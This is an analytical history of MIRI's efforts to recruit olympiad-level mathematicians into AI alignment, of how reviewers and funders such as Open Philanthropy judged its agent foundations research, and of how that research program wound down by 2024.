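Unlike a rating, a personal account can explain how an influence worked. Two IMO medallists replied to Samin's 2025 appeal for someone to contact the olympiad winners. One had entered AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and thought the plan was extremely reasonable. The other doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience, and saw no value in giving HPMOR to possible alignment researchers.

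These replies are compatible. The first medallist described personal experience, which is good evidence that the novel can help bring an olympiad medallist into the field. The second was judging a policy, and might accept that such cases exist but think them too rare to justify the effort. Neither could say how many medallists had read the novel and not acted on it.

Samin went much further in the same discussion. He said that practically everyone of Russian origin who worked on AI safety had come to it because of HPMOR, though he called this anecdotal. He thought the novel mainly made people act on their wish to save the world, and that its ideas about AI mattered much less. If he is right, the novel could bring in an excellent mathematician without affecting the kind of research they did.

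The accounts of people who joined MIRI discuss workshops and textbooks more than the novel. MIRI's account of how Soares earned a place at a workshop by studying explains how he became able to do the work, but not why he wanted to. CFAR's 2017 accounts have a different weakness, because CFAR was looking for evidence of its own influence and chose people who had ended up at MIRI.

### Why asking only those who stayed overstates the effect

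Rose described the survey of 2020 as mainly a collection of success stories. It captured very little about people who started towards longtermist work and then turned away. To see how much this can matter, imagine that a charity gives a novel to 500 olympiad contestants and gives nothing to another 500 just like them. Ten years later, the numbers working in AI safety are as follows:

| | Received the novel | Received nothing |
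|---|---|---|
| In the field, and would have been anyway | 5 | 8 |
| In the field because of the novel | 5 | 0 |
| **Total in the field** | **10** | **8** |
| Would have entered, but the novel put them off | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who surveys everyone in the field finds that ten of the 18 received the novel. If all ten remember it fondly and say it helped, the novel seems to have brought in ten people. If they are unusually good at judging what influenced them, only five will say they would not have joined without it. But the true gain is two, because the novel also drove away three people who would otherwise have joined. The survey does not include those three because they work elsewhere.

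Some people may have been put off. Open Philanthropy classed ten of its 34 items as rationalist or close to it, and these tended to get more negative reactions than the others, although some scored well. Its respondents had all stayed close enough to the field for an adviser to recommend them, so the survey would have missed anyone whom a workshop or an essay had driven away completely.

The same problem affects the survey's evidence on reaching people at school, since someone who met effective altruism or related ideas at 16 and disliked them would have been unlikely to receive the questionnaire. Respondents had first heard of these ideas at about 20 on average, and thought about 16 would have been the best age. Only five wished they had heard later. Open Philanthropy recognised that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were, but still took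 the answers as a meaningful sign that high-school outreach was promising.

The surveys lack a comparison group of similar people who did not get the book or attend the workshop. The fairest way to create one is to choose the recipients at random and later find out what everyone is doing, including those who don't reply. MIRI could have compared the careers of the 23 promising applicants who had attended its workshops by the end of 2013 with those of the 37 who had not. But if it had invited the best applicants first, the comparison would have made the workshops look more effective than they were.

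A proper trial of the books would be much harder, because so few contestants enter the field. In the example, 2 per cent of those who received the novel work in AI safety, compared with 1.6 per cent of the others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 17,000 students in each group. The IMO has about 600 contestants a year, so filling both groups would take more than 50 years. A trial of realistic size could detect only a much larger effect, or an effect on a more common outcome, such as applying to a summer camp.

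### Whether any of this led to formal work

A perfect estimate of how many people the novel or the workshops brought in would still not show that they made the research formal. Open Philanthropy asked respondents what had increased the good they expected to do, so someone who went from a CFAR workshop to proving theorems could give the same answer as someone who went on to train neural networks or prevent pandemics. Samin's ratings and MIRI's question about happiness have the same limitation.

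A survey could separate the two effects by asking people how they arrived, what they had studied or planned to work on before, and what they worked on afterwards. Suppose 12 of 20 people who came through olympiad camps did formal research, compared with five of 20 who came by other routes. The camps might have interested their students in proving theorems, or they might have chosen students who were already interested. If most of the 12 had planned careers in pure mathematics before they attended, the second explanation would be more likely.

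The few individual cases for which this information exists differ. MIRI's course list made Soares more mathematical, while Taylor came through a MIRI workshop and later turned to machine learning. Samin mentioned an informatics olympiad gold medallist who had recently contacted him and was working through ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. If the novel helped bring that person in, it led towards experiments with neural networks, where there were by then far more jobs than in agent foundations.

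The LessWrong survey contains one sign of a shared interest in MIRI's kind of problem. Its organisers asked about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a player can take two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the player to leave the first box alone, and nothing otherwise. Of all respondents, 61.4 per cent would take only the second box and 6.6 per cent would take both, while just 7.3 per cent said they did not understand the question.

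The following September, participants in MIRI's decision theory workshop devised a harder version, which they called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. MIRI was working on a type of puzzle that many LessWrong readers already knew, including hundreds who were not mathematicians. This is some evidence for a common cause in the culture around the site. But Yudkowsky had written about such problems for the same readers, so their interest may have come from him.

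## How reviewers and MIRI judged the mathematical research

Only someone who understood MIRI's theorems could judge whether they were useful. Few outsiders could do this, because MIRI's research didn't fit into any established academic field. Open Philanthropy made the most thorough attempt in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

### Open Philanthropy's review

At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months:

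| Work | Authors | Subject | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Fallenstein, Kumar | Reasoning about similar reasoners | Impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Kosoy | Logical uncertainty | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski, Soares | Logical uncertainty | Non-trivial but unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor | Logical uncertainty | Non-trivial but unimpressive |
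| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Presented in person | Logical uncertainty | None published |

All five belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that tries to describe how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what further hiring would achieve, so the review was largely a judgement on MIRI's recruits. The written papers had seven authors, six of whom had attended MIRI's workshops.

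Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher. Two of them read each written paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at that stage, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

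The reviewers had to consider whether solving MIRI's problems would make advanced AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers generally did not think the problems were crucial. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

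They judged progress by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would have done much more in that time. The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was a clear exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The comparison excludes everything else MIRI did in those 18 months.

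MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The prediction was right, but it meant MIRI would not have counted poor reviews as evidence of poor work. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to assess the research than the reviews, apart from the conversations it was already having.

Several of the advisers had formed opinions of MIRI's work years earlier. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's agenda in October 2013, as had Holden Karnofsky, who helped decide on the grant. Christiano and Dewey had been to MIRI's workshops. The advisers knew the work far better than most outsiders. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

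Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount up to $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year, MIRI's largest grant up to then. Most of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had described the alignment problem early, had helped to start CFAR and SPARC, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought that the research might turn out better than it looked and that few other donors would pay for it.

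### Whether the proof or the question was the achievement

When a critic on the EA Forum raised the review with MIRI, MIRI agreed that two of the papers contained fairly easy results. The proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. MIRI admired how Garrabrant had arrived at the question. He had started from a fault in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which fails when it has to reason about itself. MIRI thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the results were to prove and had overlooked the difficulty of working out what to prove.

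This is a fair point about such research, and it fits MIRI's concern since 2013 with turning philosophy into mathematics. It also makes the work harder to judge, because a referee can tell whether a proof is difficult but may not know how valuable a question is until somebody has used the answer.

The critic doubted that experts needed so much explanation, especially since some people involved in the review had worked with MIRI before. He bet Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

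### Dewey's doubts

Before that bet was settled, Daniel Dewey accepted much of the institute's argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He had written one of the institute's few technical papers before 2013. He agreed that advanced AI might reach a point after which nobody could correct it, and that a team with no satisfactory account of how its system should reason might then make catastrophic mistakes. He also agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were inadequate.

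He doubted, however, that a better theory of the same type would apply to the first advanced systems. He could find no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but that was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, which might have put them off. He thought this had happened in philosophy, where few professionals advocated MIRI's decision theory even though he considered it a significant advance. But AI researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as how to design a system that lets people correct it, so he took their lack of interest in this part of the agenda as a bad sign.

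His third reason was that he thought developers had a better alternative, which was to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He took this idea mainly from Christiano. If it worked, MIRI's theory would have little left to contribute. Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly. That was enough for him to want somebody to continue the research, since other funders were likely to neglect it, but he was undecided about paying MIRI to do more.

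One commenter thought it was too early to prefer Christiano's approach, which far fewer people had examined. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code for it. The commenter also pointed out that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured it. Someone else answered that Christiano had begun with MIRI's approach before moving away from it, and that probably nobody outside MIRI knew it better. The commenter named several people who might, including Demski, Kosoy and Slepnev, but they had chosen to work on these problems, so a panel of them might have been biased towards MIRI's approach.

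### One favourable review and a larger grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

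The review changed the funder's estimate less than the size of the grant suggests. The funder was still sceptical because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had better reason to think the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI, because it had made other grants in AI safety since 2016. The review shows that someone from mainstream machine learning could admire the mathematics, but one expert's opinion is limited evidence, particularly as the published explanation does not include the expert's arguments.

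### Removing confusion

Soares replied to Dewey that MIRI was worried about mistakes that look small early in a design and are very hard to correct later. He gave the example of the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs still have security flaws because of that choice. Soares didn't expect anyone to prove an AI system completely safe.

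In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. By 20, he could think clearly about the subject because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out, though he was not as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor.

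By this standard, "Logical Induction" was a success because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write one down. MIRI never expected machine learning researchers to run the algorithm. This answers the complaint that it was impractical, but not Dewey's doubt about whether clearer ideas about ideal agents would apply to trained neural networks.

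Outsiders also find it hard to tell when confusion has gone. Soares wrote that such results usually sound obvious once stated, and that the evidence for MIRI's progress was mostly abstract argument. Anna Salamon, who was on MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

### From mathematics to software

MIRI set itself one fairly definite test in June 2015, when Soares, its new executive director, said he hoped it would have a "fully naturalized AIXI" within five years. This would be a theory of how to build a safe AI if computing power were unlimited. He said he did not yet know how to write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond, even on an unlimited computer. He later called the target very ambitious. Logical induction was a step towards it, but MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020)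 does not include such a theory among the year's results.

By then MIRI had changed course more than once, first with the machine learning agenda that Taylor led in 2016. In 2017 it began looking for new ways to build AI that would be easier to understand than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. The work involved writing software to test ideas. According to Soares, it came from his own ideas and those of Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who had begun an early version about three years before. Soares and Fallenstein had both joined MIRI after attending workshops in 2013, so recruits played a large part in moving it from pure theory towards programming.

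MIRI began to recruit programmers for this research. Soares wrote that until then, it had only known how to speed up its research with an unusual type of mathematician whose taste in research closely matched its own. Applicants for the new work did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score", whereas Muehlhauser had appealed for IMO medallists in 2012. But Soares warned that people who were not excited by logical inductors would probably not like the new work either.

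In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a reason to publish them. A better understanding of how AI reasons might help others build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. MIRI's researchers also said they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about who would read their results. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers.

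It made MIRI harder to assess. Soares said in the same post that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on since 2009. Soares promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he no longer spent much time writing papers.

Two years later he reported that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had done it badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also been progressing too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Most of the work was private, so outsiders could not check which explanation was right.

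This judgment applied to the software research. MIRI continued its agent foundations work and thought its most interesting public results of 2020 were theoretical. One was Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Another was "infra-Bayesianism", by Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with reasoners that may not have considered the true explanation of what they observe.

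### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI's agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it. In 2023 MIRI decided to focus on persuading governments to halt development of smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought technical researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had surprised some of them, and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected.

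Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning over the longer term. It could, for example, use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that would help regulators set safety standards.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with separate funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter found the decision strange, because foundational research was an obvious candidate for using the extra time if governments did pause AI development.

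The change was abrupt for the researchers. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found new funding. He had spent much of his research time that year discussing the decision and then applying for grants and jobs.

Opinions of the team at MIRI remained more favorable than the decision might suggest. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought the large research push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee had reason to be kind to former colleagues, but was blunt about the 2020 push.

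### Agent foundations since then

The former team members planned to continue as independent researchers. Kosoy leads a small research group, CORAL, which develops her mathematical theory of learning agents. Iliad, an organisation that promotes mathematical work on alignment, held conferences in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, advertised for theoretical researchers in 2025, though it studies neural networks rather than idealised agents. Alignment groups therefore still want people with mathematical training, but no single institute leads recruitment as MIRI did in 2013.

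The argument about the value of the work resumed in August 2026, in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective of AI alignment. Slepnev, whose proof underlies the paper on cooperating programs, wrote that agent foundations had little connection with aligning the AI systems now under development. He said he loved it as a field of mathematics and philosophy and did not want to oversell it.

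Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a simple theory like those in physics. The retrospective's author replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. These examples show that such a guess can be wrong, but they come from fields where a simple theory turned out to exist, and the author acknowledged that some fields had not yielded one.

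### What the critics thought was wrong

The reviewers gave little support to the idea that MIRI had simply hired people who were not good enough, a problem it could have addressed by setting a higher standard or offering higher salaries. They found one paper impressive, and their comparison with an unsupervised student was at least as much about supervision as about ability. An experienced mathematician to guide the younger ones might have been more useful than another medallist. After the 2013 workshops, Muehlhauser had similarly said he wanted more senior people.

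The criticism of MIRI's problems was more serious, and hiring better mathematicians would not have answered it. If a theory of logical uncertainty would not make AI safer, MIRI would have needed to choose other problems. MIRI had chosen its problems partly for tractability. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes reliable agent design as the challenge with the most questions that researchers could work on at the time.

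A third complaint was that MIRI's work was too distant from machine learning. Open Philanthropy noted that Taylor was the only staff member with much practical experience of machine learning, and thought safety research would probably go best alongside the most advanced AI work. MIRI could correct its lack of experience by hiring or training people, and to some extent it did. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes a programme in which MIRI gave people grants to study machine learning for three months. But practical experience would not by itself have made the old problems relevant, because a researcher who knew neural networks well could still spend their time on Löb's theorem.

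A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy, who wanted more foundational research, made a different criticism. The commenter wrote that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. If this is right, MIRI recruited too narrowly, because it gave newcomers its own tutorials and reading list and preferred those who shared its taste.

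### Whether mathematical talent is still scarce

MIRI looked for olympiad winners because it thought people who could invent difficult mathematics were scarce. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and the next day had it in a form that a computer could check. A group with a list of precisely stated problems, like MIRI's in 2013, could now give them to an AI system before inviting anyone to a workshop.

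According to MIRI, an AI that instantly produced the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" would have saved less than a week. Garrabrant would still have needed to find the question. Soares made the same point more generally in 2018, writing that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that nobody yet knew how to do this for alignment.

AI can help with that half too, because testing a definition often means working out what follows from it. Most of MIRI's first workshop was taken up by failed versions of Christiano's idea about truth and probability, which an AI system might have ruled out in an afternoon. It could also have caught the misstated theorem in the draft.

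A correct proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, so someone still has to judge whether the definitions describe the right thing. In the procrastination paradox, for example, the agents correctly follow rules that handle trust wrongly. An olympiad medal is weak evidence that a person would notice this kind of fault.

A group recruiting for agent foundations today would therefore have less reason to look for fast problem-solvers and more reason to look at the questions and definitions a candidate has come up with. It would still need people with enough mathematics to understand what an AI had proved. People's advantage in choosing definitions may not last either, since OpenAI's result does not show that AI systems are bad at it.

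Before any of these proofs, Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn a more extreme conclusion about talent. According to MIRI, they believe humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer to find ways of making people smarter first, then leave alignment to them.

AI systems that can now prove MIRI's kind of theorem may also have come too late to help. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed most firmly that MIRI's theory was unlikely to matter if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. These systems are themselves products of deep learning, and they arrived halfway through that period.
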